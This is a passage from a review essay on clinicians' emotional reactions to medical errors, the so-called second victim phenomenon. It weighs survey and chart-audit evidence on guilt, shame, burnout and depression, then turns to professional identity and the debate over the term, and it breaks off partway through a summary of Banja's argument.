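The two analyses report similar rates of guilt, about half, but very different rates of anger. Surgeons seem unlikely to be so much calmer than other clinicians, so the studies probably measured anger in different ways. In the 2020 analysis, more clinicians reported regret or remorse than guilt, which fits the suggestion that some of them feel agent-regret without thinking they did wrong. This is weak evidence, though, because remorse is close to guilt and the two figures may come from different sets of studies.

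Even the closer agreement needs some caution, because the studies that Bryan and colleagues averaged had found very different rates. *I²*, the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, was about 99 percent for anxiety, guilt and shame. The interval of 41 to 66 percent for guilt shows how uncertain the average is, but the rate in a particular hospital could easily fall outside it.

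The symptoms usually fade, but not for everyone. Bryan and colleagues include a survey of 467 American urologists in which 74 percent said the emotional effects had lasted less than six months, and 13 percent still had them after a year. Among the Japanese respondents, about a fifth had no symptoms and about a third recovered within a month. Another fifth took up to a year, 13.9 percent took longer, and 9.7 percent still had symptoms more than a year later. Recovery took longer when the patient was more seriously harmed, although the correlation was weak (0.15).

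### Why the figures vary so much

Estimates of how many clinicians become second victims vary widely, partly because studies ask about different periods, and a longer period allows more time for something to go wrong. Vanhaecht and colleagues cite rates of between 9 and 38.7 percent over six months, and of up to 86.3 percent over five years.

Estimates of how common the second-victim experience is can depend on the question asked. *The aftermath of adverse events in Spanish primary care* reports that 62.5 percent of primary care staff and 72.5 percent of hospital staff had experienced it in the previous five years, either themselves or "through colleagues". If an error badly shook one of twenty nurses on a ward and the others knew about it, all twenty could truthfully say yes. In an earlier survey, Scott and colleagues asked staff at their own hospital only whether a safety event in the past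 year had caused them personal problems, such as anxiety or doubts about their ability to do the job. Of 1,160 respondents, 175 (15 percent) said yes.

Aikawa and colleagues found a rate of 78.1 percent by asking people about their most memorable incident and counting any reaction from a long list. In about a third of these incidents, the patient had died. The rate covers reactions to the worst event of careers that had lasted 26 years on average, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many of its staff are in difficulty this year.

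Survey results also depend on who responds. The Japanese questionnaire went to mailing lists with 18,266 members, including members of patient safety societies, and only 4.8 percent returned usable answers. People with painful experiences may be more likely to respond, which would inflate the rate. But one person approached by Scott and colleagues declined to take part because they did not want to revisit the event, and if many others feel that way, surveys will miss some of the worst cases. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without information about the people who did not respond.

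Finally, a checklist and a clinical scale measure different things. More than half the surgeons in Bryan and colleagues' analysis reported anxiety after an adverse event. But when Sligter and colleagues gave 292 Dutch orthopaedic surgeons a standard anxiety and depression scale, only 8.3 percent scored as anxious, compared with 6 percent of the general population. Most people who make a serious mistake will be anxious for a while, but far fewer will have an anxiety problem when surveyed months or years later.

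Clinical scales can also produce high figures. In *Anxiety and Depression and Related Risk Factors in Italian Healthcare Providers*, 284 people who had been involved in an adverse event completed two anxiety scales, and 58 to 59 percent scored above the cut-off on each. Results from screening for post-traumatic stress vary even more. Bryan and colleagues cite one study in which one of 292 surgeons screened positive, and another, using a different questionnaire, in which 17 of 47 passed the threshold for clinical concern. The choice of scale and cut-off could explain much of the gap, and so could the kind of event.

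### Shame in the surveys

Finding out how many clinicians feel shame is harder still. Bryan and colleagues combine shame with embarrassment, and *Intraoperative adverse events among surgeons in Singapore*, one of the studies they pool, found that 21 percent of surgeons reported "professional embarrassment". The pooled figure of 30.7 percent could overstate shame, because people can be embarrassed without being ashamed, or understate it if ashamed surgeons avoid the word.

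Scott and colleagues' list of common symptoms includes frustration (77 percent), loss of confidence (65 percent), remorse (61 percent) and self-doubt (52 percent), but neither shame nor guilt. Shame may be absent because it wasn't on the prepared list of symptoms that interviewers showed participants, or because fewer than ten people reported it. Something like shame does appear in the transcripts. One participant spent months imagining that everyone on the unit thought of them as "this loser who doesn't know what is going on".

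Studies that measure shame and guilt separately usually find more guilt. In Aikawa and colleagues' survey, 49.0 percent reported guilt and 16.0 percent shame. Both were more common among those directly involved in the incident (52.4 and 17.7 percent) than among observers (40.4 and 11.6 percent). *Second victim syndrome in intensive care unit healthcare workers* found rates of 27 to 35 percent for shame and 12 to 68 percent for guilt across the studies it reviewed. On these figures, most distressed clinicians do not report shame, which makes it hard to explain widespread silence by shame alone.

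Surveys may record some shame under other labels, such as fear. In the Japanese survey, 23.3 percent of those directly involved feared their colleagues' judgment, a larger share than reported shame. Costeira, Junqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Second Victim Experience Among Western Nurses*, found that nurses reported fear more often than any other emotion. They feared contempt and no longer being competent, as well as lawsuits. An answer of "fear of judgment" doesn't show whether a nurse already feels contempt for herself or thinks her colleagues' contempt would be wrong.

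### The Second Victim Experience and Support Tool

Researchers who want something more systematic than a list of symptoms often use the Second Victim Experience and Support Tool, or SVEST. The revised version has 35 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Aikawa and colleagues, who used a Japanese translation, describe nine subscales:

- psychological distress, physical distress and professional self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do the job);
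- support from colleagues, from supervisors and from the institution;
- resilience;
- intention to leave the job, and absenteeism.

A higher score is always worse, so a high score for colleague support means the person felt unsupported. An average of 4 or more on a subscale counts as agreement that the problem is present. In a separate part, people rate how much they would want each of seven kinds of help, such as a quiet place to recover or a respected colleague to talk to. The colleague was the most popular choice in Japan, where 76.3 percent wanted one.

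The SVEST produced much lower figures than the checklist. Of the 884 people who completed both, 78.1 percent reported at least one reaction on the checklist, but on the SVEST only 29.0 percent reached the threshold for psychological distress, 15.8 percent for reduced self-efficacy and 12.1 percent for physical distress. On a combined score for all three, 11.9 percent reached the threshold. The results are compatible, because most of these clinicians had reacted in some way to a bad event but only a minority agreed with statements describing serious distress.

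The SVEST has no subscale for shame or guilt. Its self-efficacy subscale comes closest to measuring self-judgment, but it concerns ability at work, and a nurse may lose confidence in calculating doses without thinking she is a bad nurse or a bad person. A high score on psychological distress could also come from guilt, fear or grief. A study that relates SVEST scores to reporting or disclosure may therefore show that distress matters, but it cannot isolate the role of shame.

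### Who is most distressed

Aikawa and colleagues used the SVEST to look for predictors of distress, which they defined as the average of psychological distress, physical distress and reduced self-efficacy. Support from colleagues was the factor most strongly linked to lower distress in a regression that held the other factors constant. For each additional point of support on the five-point scale, distress was 0.58 points lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.51 to 0.66). A department that did not punish errors also went with lower distress, but the difference was only 0.13 points.

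Women scored 0.24 points higher than men, and people with five years' experience or less scored 0.15 points higher than those with more than fifteen. People whose patient had died or suffered other very serious harm scored 0.14 points higher than those whose patient was unharmed. Support from supervisors and the institution made no clear difference after adjustment for the other factors.

The figure for colleagues probably overstates how much they can help. Respondents rated their own distress and their colleagues' kindness on the same questionnaire, often years after the event. Those who were still miserable may have remembered their colleagues as colder than they were. Distressed people may also withdraw, as Scott's second stage suggests, and so receive less support. Support probably does help, since participants in Scott's interviews said they had wanted it, but a survey taken at one point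 in time cannot show how much.

Better teamwork was unexpectedly associated with slightly more distress. Aikawa and colleagues suggest that close teams talk more openly about errors, or that Japanese culture tolerates failure poorly. The result may instead come from the overlap between teamwork and colleague support. A model that already adjusts for support compares equally supportive teams that differ in teamwork, and the remaining association with distress may mostly reflect the pain of letting down a good team, or noise.

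The difference between women and men also has more than one possible explanation. *The second victim phenomenon's impact in male and female healthcare workers* (Neves, Pérez-Jover and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 articles and found that women reported stronger anxiety after severe events, while men were more reluctant to seek support. Men may suffer less, or they may be less willing to admit distress. The review also found that people judge women more harshly than men after an error, so some of women's extra distress may be a response to worse treatment.

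### Japan and the United States

In *The impact of medical errors on healthcare professionals*, Takatani, Minami and colleagues (2026) asked staff at 14 Japanese hospitals how they would react to a severe error and compared their answers with those from an earlier American survey. They matched 185 people from each country on profession, specialty and years of experience.

The Japanese clinicians were much more likely than the Americans to expect guilt (94.6 against 61.6 percent) and anxiety (84.9 against 55.7 percent), and to say they would consider leaving their job or profession (30.8 against 8.6 percent). More of them said that talking to colleagues would help (70.8 against 58.4 percent), but fewer said they would do it (48.6 against 61.1 percent).

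Takatani and colleagues attribute this reluctance partly to a Japanese culture of shame and a wish not to burden others, but they report no figure for shame. In the survey by Aikawa and colleagues, 16.0 percent of Japanese clinicians reported shame, compared with 27 to 35 percent in the studies of intensive care. The surveys differ too much to conclude that Japanese clinicians feel less shame, but they provide no evidence that shame is unusually common in Japan.

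Legal risk is a plausible alternative to shame as an explanation for doctors' silence. Japanese doctors must report any "abnormal death" to the police within 24 hours, but it is unclear what counts as abnormal, and police have investigated doctors for negligence as a result. A doctor who feels no shame may still keep quiet because a colleague might later be a witness against him. Takatani and colleagues also give the law a large role, but their survey cannot separate its effect from that of shame.

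Clinicians' predictions about imagined errors may overstate their distress after real ones. In Aikawa and colleagues' survey of Japanese clinicians, 52.4 percent of those who had been involved in an incident reported guilt, far fewer than the 94.6 percent who predicted it. Only 15.6 percent had considered changing career, and 4.6 percent had left their job. Many of the real incidents were less serious than the imagined ones, which would explain part of the gap, but people may also expect to feel worse than they do.

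If so, the contrast between the countries could partly reflect experience. Only 11.9 percent of the Japanese group said they had ever been involved in an error that killed or severely harmed a patient, compared with 73.0 percent of the Americans, so the Americans may have been recalling real errors while the Japanese imagined them. Even that difference is doubtful, because the Japanese questionnaire asked directly about involvement, whereas the American one had a negatively worded option at the end of a list of checkboxes. An American who missed that box would apparently have been counted as involved.

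### The dispute over the name

In a 2019 BMJ article, Clarkson and colleagues called for the term "second victim" to be abandoned because it obscures responsibility and offends families whose relatives were harmed. Vanhaecht and colleagues summarise the case that such critics make. People usually think of a victim as someone to whom misfortune happened, so calling clinicians victims can make the patient's injury look like bad luck that nobody could have prevented. Sympathy for the clinician may then make it seem less urgent to find out what went wrong, and families may feel that the profession is protecting its members.

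The objection is strongest when someone clearly made a mistake, as Ofri did in the insulin case. It would be odd to tell her patient that he and she were both victims of her order. The word "victim" suits DW better, if he did nothing wrong, although his patient might still dislike hearing it.

Petersen replied, also in the BMJ, defending the term for frontline workers. As Vanhaecht and colleagues give the argument, most incidents come from organisational flaws that individual workers cannot control, so the worker is a victim of the same conditions as the patient. Wu had made a similar point in 2000, when he wrote that many errors are built into routines and devices. Gómez-Durán and colleagues also replied, arguing that neglecting second victims would not help harmed patients or make care safer. In 2017, an international group that included patients had already recommended keeping the term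 because clinicians, managers and policymakers were coming to use it widely.

Petersen's reply is the best of these because it answers the point about responsibility. However, it works only where the organisation set the clinician up to fail, which an investigation has to establish case by case. Applying the label to every distressed clinician assumes that the organisation was at fault. The reply from Gómez-Durán and colleagues defends helping clinicians, which a hospital can do without calling them victims. Wide use is a practical reason for keeping the term, but it does not answer the objection of a family that finds it insulting.

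The critics suggest that the word "victim" makes clinicians passive or less accountable, but Vanhaecht and colleagues cite no evidence that it changes how anyone behaves. The complaint that the word is offensive does not depend on such evidence. The European network was not well placed to judge that complaint, because all nine experts at its final meeting were members and it planned to discuss the definition further with patient groups after publishing it. *Repercussions of the second victim phenomenon on health care workers* (Costa, Pestana and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2022 definition as a response to the critics. The definition puts patients and families first but keeps the word the critics objected to.

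A smaller disagreement concerns the word "syndrome" in "second victim syndrome". Critics say it turns a normal human reaction into an illness, and Aikawa and colleagues prefer "phenomenon" for that reason. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but keep "syndrome" because most of the literature they reviewed uses it. The Hospitalist's *When your medical error harmed a patient and you're wracked with guilt* reports that medicine is moving away from "second victim" altogether, but researchers still used the term in paper titles in 2026.

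## Burnout and depression after an error

In second-victim studies, researchers mostly ask clinicians how they reacted to a single event. A larger body of research compares rates of burnout and depression, which can last much longer, between clinicians who report a recent error and those who don't. Nearly all of this research relies on clinicians' willingness to admit errors to researchers, so anyone studying concealment has to treat it carefully.

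### What burnout is

Burnout is a combination of work-related exhaustion, detachment from patients and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Abd Elsadek, Kassem and colleagues (2025), in *Burnout, depression, and medication errors among family physicians*, cite the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, which attributes burnout to prolonged, unmanaged stress at work and lists it as an occupational syndrome. The usual measure is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a 22-item questionnaire on how often a person has certain feelings, from "never" to "daily". It gives three scores:

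- **Emotional exhaustion**, from 0 to 54, where 27 or more is high.
- **Depersonalisation**, the inventory's term for detachment, from 0 to 30, where 10 or more is high.
- **Personal accomplishment**, from 0 to 48, where a low score is a sign of burnout.

Researchers often use these scores to classify doctors as burnt out or not, and most of the studies below count only exhaustion and depersonalisation. A doctor who no longer believes she is any good at her job, but is neither exhausted nor detached, would therefore not count as burnt out. Personal accomplishment is the dimension closest to self-image, so leaving it out makes these studies less informative about shame.

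Burnout affects a person's relationship to work but, unlike depression, usually spares their personal life, according to Fahrenkopf, Sectish and colleagues (2008) in *Rates of medication errors among depressed and burnt out residents*. Of the 24 residents in that study who met the criteria for depression, 23 were also burnt out, but only a quarter of the 92 burnt-out residents were depressed.

Short-lived distress differs from both burnout and depression. Costa and colleagues describe acute stress symptoms as starting within days of an event and lasting no more than a month. A nurse who sleeps badly for a fortnight after giving the wrong drug is distressed, but that alone does not mean she is burnt out or depressed.

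### Which comes first

A single survey of doctors cannot show whether errors lead to burnout or burnout leads to errors. For *Association of Perceived Medical Errors With Resident Distress and Empathy* (2006), West, Huschka and colleagues therefore followed 184 internal medicine residents at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, some of them for almost three years. Every three months, the residents reported whether they were concerned that they had made a major medical error since the last survey. West and colleagues left "major" undefined because they wanted to know what the residents themselves regarded as major errors. Every six months, the residents also answered questions on burnout and depression.

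About a third of the residents reported at least one error. Those who had just reported one scored 4.6 points higher on emotional exhaustion (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.5), 2.5 points higher on depersonalisation and 2.6 points lower on personal accomplishment. For comparison, nine points separate the "low" and "high" bands for exhaustion. Residents who had just reported an error also had 3.29 times the odds of screening positive for depression (1.90 to 5.64).

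West and colleagues also found that burnout predicted later errors. Each extra point of depersonalisation raised the odds of reporting an error in the next three months by 10 percent, and each extra point of exhaustion raised them by 7 percent. Depression did not clearly predict later errors (odds ratio 1.93, confidence interval 0.93 to 3.99). West and colleagues suggest a cycle in which errors cause distress, which causes further errors.

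The depression result calls for some caution because residents were screened with two questions about the past month. One was whether they had often felt "down, depressed, or hopeless", and a yes to either counted as positive. West and colleagues estimated that a resident who screened positive had at most about an even chance of having major depression. Some of those who screened positive after an error may have been going through a bad few weeks rather than major depression.

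The evidence for a cycle is also weaker than the timing suggests, because the models did not adjust for how burnt out a resident had been before the error. A resident who was exhausted and error-prone throughout training would contribute to both links even if neither problem caused the other. A very self-critical resident might do the same, by calling more slips "major errors" and feeling worse about work in general. West and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure personality or lack of sleep, but adjusting for recent life events, type of rotation and coping strategies made little difference.

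Two later studies that followed doctors over time share the main limitation of counting only errors that doctors believed they had made and were prepared to admit. In a second study of residents, summarised in the National Academy of Medicine's *Association of Resident Fatigue and Distress with Perceived Medical Errors*, 139 of 356 reported a major error, and those who were burnt out or screened positive for depression were more likely to report one later. *Hope Modified the Association between Distress and Incidence of Self-Perceived Medical Errors* followed 836 Japanese physicians for a year, 183 of whom reported a major error.

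### Large surveys of practising doctors

In *Burnout and Medical Errors Among American Surgeons*, Shanafelt, Balch and colleagues (2009) asked 24,922 members of the American College of Surgeons whether they were concerned that they had made a major error in the past three months. Of the 7,905 who replied, 700 (8.9 percent) said they were. Among these surgeons, 54.9 percent screened positive for depression, compared with 27.5 percent of the others. After adjustment for other personal and professional factors, the odds of reporting an error were 2.02 times as high among burnt-out surgeons and 2.22 times as high among those who screened positive for depression.

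The surgeons who reported an error also chose its main cause from a list. Only 15 percent blamed a system problem, such as someone misreading an order, while about 70 percent chose something about themselves. The most common answer was a lapse in judgment (32 percent), and only 4.5 percent chose lack of knowledge. According to Tracy and Robins's appraisal theory, a lapse is a specific and changeable cause, so it should produce guilt more often than shame. But the list had no option such as "I'm not a good enough surgeon", and an ashamed surgeon might have ticked "lapse in judgment" as the closest option.

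Tawfik, Profit and colleagues (2018), in *Physician Burnout, Well-being, and Work Unit Safety Grades*, extended the research to American physicians in all specialties. Of the 6,586 they analysed, 691 (10.5 percent) reported a major error in the past three months. The physicians said that more than half of these errors had no effect on the patient, but 30 patients died. Among physicians who reported an error, 77.6 percent had burnout, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.22 (1.79 to 2.76).

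A badly run workplace could cause both burnout and errors, so Tawfik and colleagues asked physicians to grade the safety of their workplace from A to F. Physicians who gave poor grades were much more likely to report an error. But even among those who gave an A, 9.2 percent of physicians with burnout reported an error, compared with 3.7 percent of those without. This makes it less likely that poor workplaces explain the whole link between burnout and errors, although physicians with burnout may have graded their workplaces more harshly.

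Response rates were low in both surveys. About a third of the surgeons replied, and 19.2 percent of the physicians who opened Tawfik and colleagues' invitation completed the questionnaire. The surveys also share authors with the Mayo Clinic study and use nearly the same question about errors. Their agreement shows that the result is repeatable, but not that the question measures errors well.

### Errors admitted and errors made

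Burnout could raise the number of errors that doctors report without raising the number they make. A burnt-out doctor might notice more of her mistakes, regard more of them as major, or be more willing to admit them. Shanafelt and colleagues recognise that distress might increase reporting through self-blame or reduce it through denial.

Suppose that 20 in every 100 doctors make a major error, whether or not they are burnt out. If 16 of the 20 burnt-out doctors who made an error admit it, but only 8 of the 20 who were not burnt out do, a survey would find an odds ratio of about 2.2. That is as large as the one Tawfik and colleagues found, even though burnout causes no errors in this example.

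Shanafelt et al. and Tawfik et al. both defend self-reports by citing a study that found a high correlation between the errors physicians report and the events in medical records. That correlation is some evidence that the reported errors happened, but it doesn't show that burnt-out doctors admit the same share of their errors as other doctors, which the comparison between the two groups assumes.

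Fahrenkopf and colleagues studied the problem more directly by checking patients' charts for errors as well as collecting self-reports. They recruited 123 paediatric residents, half of those eligible, at three American children's hospitals in 2003. At two of the hospitals, trained nurses and physicians reviewed charts and medication orders every day without knowing which residents were depressed or burnt out. In 6,078 orders by participating residents, they found 45 errors, such as a painkiller order with no frequency or a morphine order on the wrong patient's form. None harmed anyone.

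Burnt-out residents reported an average of 2.3 errors over the previous month, compared with 1.0 for the others. The charts did not show this difference. Burnt-out residents made 0.45 medication errors a month (0.20 to 0.98) and the others made 0.53 (0.21 to 1.33). The *P* value for this comparison is 0.2 in the abstract and 0.4 in the main text, but chance could easily explain the difference in either case.

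Depressed residents, by contrast, made more errors according to the charts: 1.55 a month (0.57 to 4.22) compared with 0.25 (0.14 to 0.46), about six times as many. These errors are unlikely to have caused the depression, since many were small omissions that the resident may never have heard about. More plausibly, depression or something that goes with it led to the errors. The depressed residents were much more likely to report trouble concentrating at work (70 against 38 percent).

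The sixfold difference is based on very few people. Nineteen depressed residents made 24 errors, and one of them made 11. The other 18 made 13 errors, or about 0.7 each, while the 82 residents who were not depressed made 21, or about 0.26 each. Fahrenkopf and colleagues report that the difference was still statistically significant after they excluded the resident with 11 errors, but it was clearly smaller. *Depressed Medical Trainees Make More Errors* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2008) reported that an editorial published with the study called the findings "far from conclusive".

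The result for burnout is also uncertain, because the intervals are wide enough to include both a doubling and a halving of the error rate. The charts also covered only medication errors on the wards, whereas residents asked about mistakes might have been thinking of a missed diagnosis. Burnt-out residents may therefore have overstated their errors, residents without burnout may have understated theirs, or burnt-out residents may have made more errors of a kind that the charts did not cover.

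A larger chart study by Abd Elsadek and colleagues matches Fahrenkopf and colleagues' finding on burnout but not their finding on depression. Two pharmacists checked 5,900 handwritten prescriptions by 118 family physicians in Alexandria, Egypt, and found 6,543 errors among 14,121 prescribed medicines. Neither burnt-out nor depressed physicians had a clearly higher error rate. The findings on depression may differ partly because many of these errors look like habits. About a quarter were missing or incorrect patient details, and a doctor who always leaves out a child's weight will do so in any state of mind. Counting such errors would not be a sensitive test of whether depression causes lapses.

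The table sets the two surveys beside the two chart studies. Figures above 1 mean more errors among burnt-out or depressed doctors.

| Study | How errors were counted | Burnout | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanafelt and colleagues, 7,905 surgeons | Admitted in a survey | 2.02 (odds ratio) | 2.22 (odds ratio) |
| Tawfik and colleagues, 6,586 physicians | Admitted in a survey | 2.22 (odds ratio) | 2.76 (odds ratio, unadjusted) |
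| Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 101 residents | Found in charts and orders | 0.85 (ratio of rates) | 6.2 (ratio of rates) |
| Abd Elsadek and colleagues, 118 physicians | Found in prescriptions | 1.09 (ratio of rates) | 1.03 (ratio of rates) |

Abd Elsadek and colleagues also describe a survey of 7,395 American surgical residents in which those with burnout were three times as likely to report a harmful error, yet their patients did no worse after operations. Patient outcomes are an indirect test of one resident's performance because recovery depends on a team, but the finding still fits the pattern in the table.

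### Reviews and meta-analyses

*Evidence Relating Health Care Provider Burnout and Quality of Care* (Tawfik, Scheid and colleagues, 2019) pooled 123 publications covering 241,553 healthcare workers. Of 114 combinations of a burnout measure and a quality measure, 58 linked burnout to worse care, 6 linked it to better care, and 50 showed no significant effect.

They also checked whether the literature contained too many positive results. Given the size of the studies and of the typical effect, about 62 percent of results should have been statistically significant, but 73 percent were. This surplus suggests that researchers or journals favoured positive findings, so the true effect may be smaller than the published one. The surplus was largest for the least rigorous measures of quality, which did not include medical errors. In Healio's *Effect of burnout on quality of care may be exaggerated*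 (2019), Tawfik said the relationship still appeared "moderately strong". In an editorial published with the analysis and reported by MDedge, Dewa and colleagues accepted that burnout is associated with lower quality but found no clear answer about how much it matters.

More recent reviews have focused on the difference between admitted and observed errors. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, published in 2026, cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 20,643 physicians, in which the odds of self-reported errors were 2.72 times as high with burnout (2.19 to 3.37). It then describes the dimensions of burnout as predicting "error risk", a stronger claim than self-reports support. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care*, a 2025 review of reviews, notes that two of the reviews it covered linked burnout to errors that clinicians perceived but not to errors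 found in chart audits.

Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2026), in *Burnout and patient safety*, make the most thorough criticism of the evidence linking burnout to patient harm. They examined the individual studies in eight quantitative reviews and found that few had used formally recorded outcomes. In the largest review, which covered nurses, four of the 85 studies had used them, and in a review of surgeons, none had. The studies that did use them had inconsistent results. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify treating burnout as a direct predictor of harm to patients.

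Some of the positive results came from studies of whole units. In one that Montgomery and colleagues describe, intensive care units whose staff were more exhausted on average had higher death rates than expected for their patients. An understaffed unit would probably have both exhausted staff and more deaths, so burnout there may be a sign of unsafe conditions rather than the cause of the deaths.

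Even recorded outcomes can depend on what staff choose to report. Deaths are recorded regardless, but incidents are recorded only if someone reports them. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that exhausted staff in an unsafe unit may become unusually watchful and report more. If so, a hospital that counts incident reports could mistake its staff's openness for a sign of danger.

### Hidden errors

Surveys that rely on doctors to report their own errors can misstate the link between distress and errors. They understate it if shame leads some distressed doctors to deny errors even on an anonymous form, and overstate it if distress makes doctors admit more. The second possibility better fits Fahrenkopf and colleagues' study, in which residents with burnout reported more than twice as many errors as those without, but their charts showed no more errors.

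This is some evidence against the idea that distressed clinicians generally hide their mistakes, but admitting an error to researchers is very different from admitting it to a patient. Fahrenkopf and colleagues had promised the residents confidentiality and no disciplinary action, and a resident could have reported errors on the questionnaire without mentioning them on the ward.

In the survey by West and colleagues, residents said they had discussed 97 percent of their reported errors with at least one person. They had discussed 83 percent with other residents, 65 percent with family or friends, and only 54 percent with supervising doctors. West and colleagues give no figure for patients. Residents who admit errors on a survey are probably more open than average, yet even these residents had often not told a supervisor.

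Burnout might also keep clinicians quiet for reasons unrelated to shame. A nurse may be too exhausted to fill out an incident form after a double shift, and a doctor who has become detached from patients may not much care whether a family knows what happened.

To measure concealment, researchers would have to start with errors that someone else found, establish that the clinician knew about each one, and check whom the clinician told. Fahrenkopf and colleagues had charts and self-reports for the same residents, but compared totals for each group and did not match individual errors, so their results cannot show whether any resident kept quiet about a particular mistake.

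## Professional identity and self-image

Researchers studying concealment have to establish whether the clinician knew about the error, which even the clinician can find hard to judge. A surgeon may clearly see that a patient was injured during an operation and still come to believe that nobody did anything wrong. On one account, surgeons believe this because believing otherwise would conflict with their self-image.

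A person's *professional identity* is their understanding of themselves as a doctor, nurse or other clinician. An *identity threat* is an event or information that casts doubt on that identity or on the person's self-image as good and competent. Shame is one possible response, but a clinician might also get angry, study harder or deny that anything happened.

### When worth rests on competence

Bynum, Jackson and colleagues help explain in *Shame at the Gates of Medicine* why the same failure threatens some people more than others. They asked 12 students who hoped to enter medical school to draw an experience of shame, then interviewed them about it. They divide a person's self-concept into identities, such as "future doctor", and *contingencies of self-esteem*, the conditions a person feels they must meet to have worth. Having to retake the admissions test could badly shake students in the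 study, and one would expect it to shake them most if they felt their worth depended on their marks.

An error damages a clinician's sense of worth in this way only if the clinician believes that their worth depends on being competent and that competent people don't make such errors. Someone who doubts either belief is better protected. A nurse who values herself partly for being kind, or who thinks that good nurses sometimes give the wrong dose, can admit the mistake without concluding that she is worthless.

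Bynum's account in Academic Medicine shows how one event can outweigh a clinician's earlier view of himself. As a resident, he tore a patient's vagina while trying to save a baby after the placenta had separated too early. He and others had thought he was a fairly strong resident, but after the tear he decided that he had fooled everyone, rather than that a strong resident had had a terrible day. He came to see the injury as possibly unavoidable, given the emergency, only after talking to people he trusted.

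### Errors of skill and errors of character

A profession can also make it easier or harder to admit an error and remain a member in good standing. The best-known study of this is by the sociologist Charles Bosk, who spent 18 months in the early 1970s following surgeons in a training programme on their rounds, into the operating room and to their conferences. Bosk, in *Forgive and Remember* (1979), sorted the errors he saw into four kinds, which a surgeon writing for the Association for Academic Surgery summarises:

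- **Technical errors** are failures of skill. Surgeons expect everyone to make some.
- **Judgmental errors** are wrong choices of treatment, which surgeons identify largely by the bad result.
- **Normative errors** are failures, in the eyes of others, to carry out one's duties conscientiously. A resident might sleep through a page, for example.
- **Quasi-normative errors** break the personal rules of one senior surgeon, such as which thread to use for securing a chest tube.

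Surgeons forgave errors of technique and judgment much more readily than normative errors, which suggested a defect of character. The Association for Academic Surgery gives failing to tell a senior colleague about an event as an example of a normative error. A resident who nicks a blood vessel has therefore made a technical error, and saying nothing about it would add a normative one. Admitting the error and calling for help protects the resident's standing.

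The main place for confession was the morbidity and mortality conference. Russell (2025), in *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, recounts Bosk's view that surgeons there had to "wear the hair shirt", meaning confess publicly and ask their colleagues for forgiveness. The group excluded or ostracised those who would not. Russell thinks the conferences have become more civil and constructive since then, although this varies between hospitals.

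In *Morbidity and Mortality*, published in Virginia Quarterly Review, the surgeon Pauline Chen describes presenting a patient's death at a morbidity and mortality conference when she was a second-year resident. The patient, whom she calls Dutch Smulder, pulled out his breathing tube the night after an operation to remove his oesophagus, and he died despite her attempt to open an airway through his neck. In the following days she dreamt so vividly that she had loosened his wrist restraints earlier that night that she no longer knew whether she had really done it. At the conference she presented the case in a flat, impersonal voice and, by her account, did not mention this fear. The department chief blamed the layout of the temporary intensive care unit, and colleagues slapped her on the back.

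Chen did not know whether she had made an error, so she was not hiding a known one. But the people at the conference could forgive her only for the story she presented. Outside the conference, she did not talk about the death with her fellow residents or her family.

Bosk's surgeons also confessed to one another rather than to patients. According to *Education of a Knife* in The Nation, Bosk found that doctors largely police themselves and decide which transgressions are significant. A surgeon could therefore be completely open at the conference and keep colleagues' respect without ever telling the family.

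In three studies reported in the Journal of Management Studies, two in workplaces and one an experiment, leaders judged employees who shared their errors to be less able but more honest. Neither effect was clearly larger. If surgeons care more about character than about a single lapse of skill, as Bosk found, admitting an error should help a surgeon's reputation more than it hurts, but only if colleagues are likely to find out anyway. When Ofri missed the bleeding in her patient's skull and nobody noticed, telling someone would have somewhat damaged her reputation for skill, while silence did her no harm that others could see.

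### Three beliefs that cannot all be true

Interviews with surgeons suggest that self-doubt comes very soon after an adverse event. For *Waking up the next morning*, Luu, Patel and colleagues (2012) interviewed 20 surgeons for an hour each about past adverse events, then interviewed six general surgeons about their more immediate reactions to 28 further events. Hindsight is less of a problem in the later interviews than in most research of this kind.

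In the "kick", the first of four phases, surgeons ask whether they are good enough. They do not ask whether the event was their fault until the "fall", and during the recovery they ask what they can learn from it. Over time, these reactions affect their personal and professional identities. If this order is right, surgeons doubt themselves before they have worked out what they did, which would explain how a complication that was not their fault could threaten their identity as much as an error does.

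Luu, Gallinger and Moulton noted in an earlier report on the same research, *Psychological Reactions of Surgeons to Error* (2010), that surgeons spoke mainly of their concern for the patient and mentioned self-esteem and reputation only when questioned further. The surgeons may have been reluctant to admit concerns about themselves, or the questions may have prompted those concerns. Luu and colleagues also compared the surgeons' conflicting thoughts about themselves to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together.

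After an error, a surgeon might hold three conflicting beliefs: "I am a good surgeon", "I made an error that hurt this patient", and "good surgeons don't make errors like that". Giving up any one of them removes the conflict, but dissonance alone does not predict which one the surgeon will give up. A surgeon who stops believing that they are good may become ashamed, as Bynum did. One who accepts that good surgeons make such errors can keep their self-respect and an accurate account of what happened.

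Some trainees seem to manage something like this. For *How Shame Shaped Me* (2025), Haischer-Rollo, Meyer, Bynum (the senior author) and colleagues interviewed nine final-year trainees at two American military medical centres, using photographs to help them talk about shame. The triggers included mistakes in patient care, failed board exams and remedial training. Shame first caused what the study calls *identity disruption*, in which trainees distanced themselves from their professional community, and some became isolated and anxious or felt that they didn't belong. This often led to *identity work*, in which they changed how they talked to themselves, took more control of their situation, and rethought what kind of doctor they were trying to be.

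Shame could therefore prompt useful change, though it sometimes moved trainees away from their ideal version of themselves. The study probably makes good outcomes look more common than they are, because all nine trainees had almost finished training, and anyone who had left medicine after a shameful error could not have taken part. It also cannot show that shame was necessary, since a trainee who felt only guilt might have done the same work with less suffering.

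### Banja's argument

The remaining way out is to stop believing that one made a harmful error. Surgeons told Luu and colleagues that adverse events affected their judgment of the case in question through "minimisation", and that they overcompensated in later cases. The fullest account of how clinicians play down their errors comes from the ethicist John Banja, in his book *Medical errors and medical narcissism* (2005). His argument runs roughly as follows:

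1. Clinicians need to see themselves as competent. Supervisors have often expected trainees to make no errors, patients expect perfection, and many clinicians come to believe that they should never appear ignorant or wrong.
2. An error contradicts this self-image.
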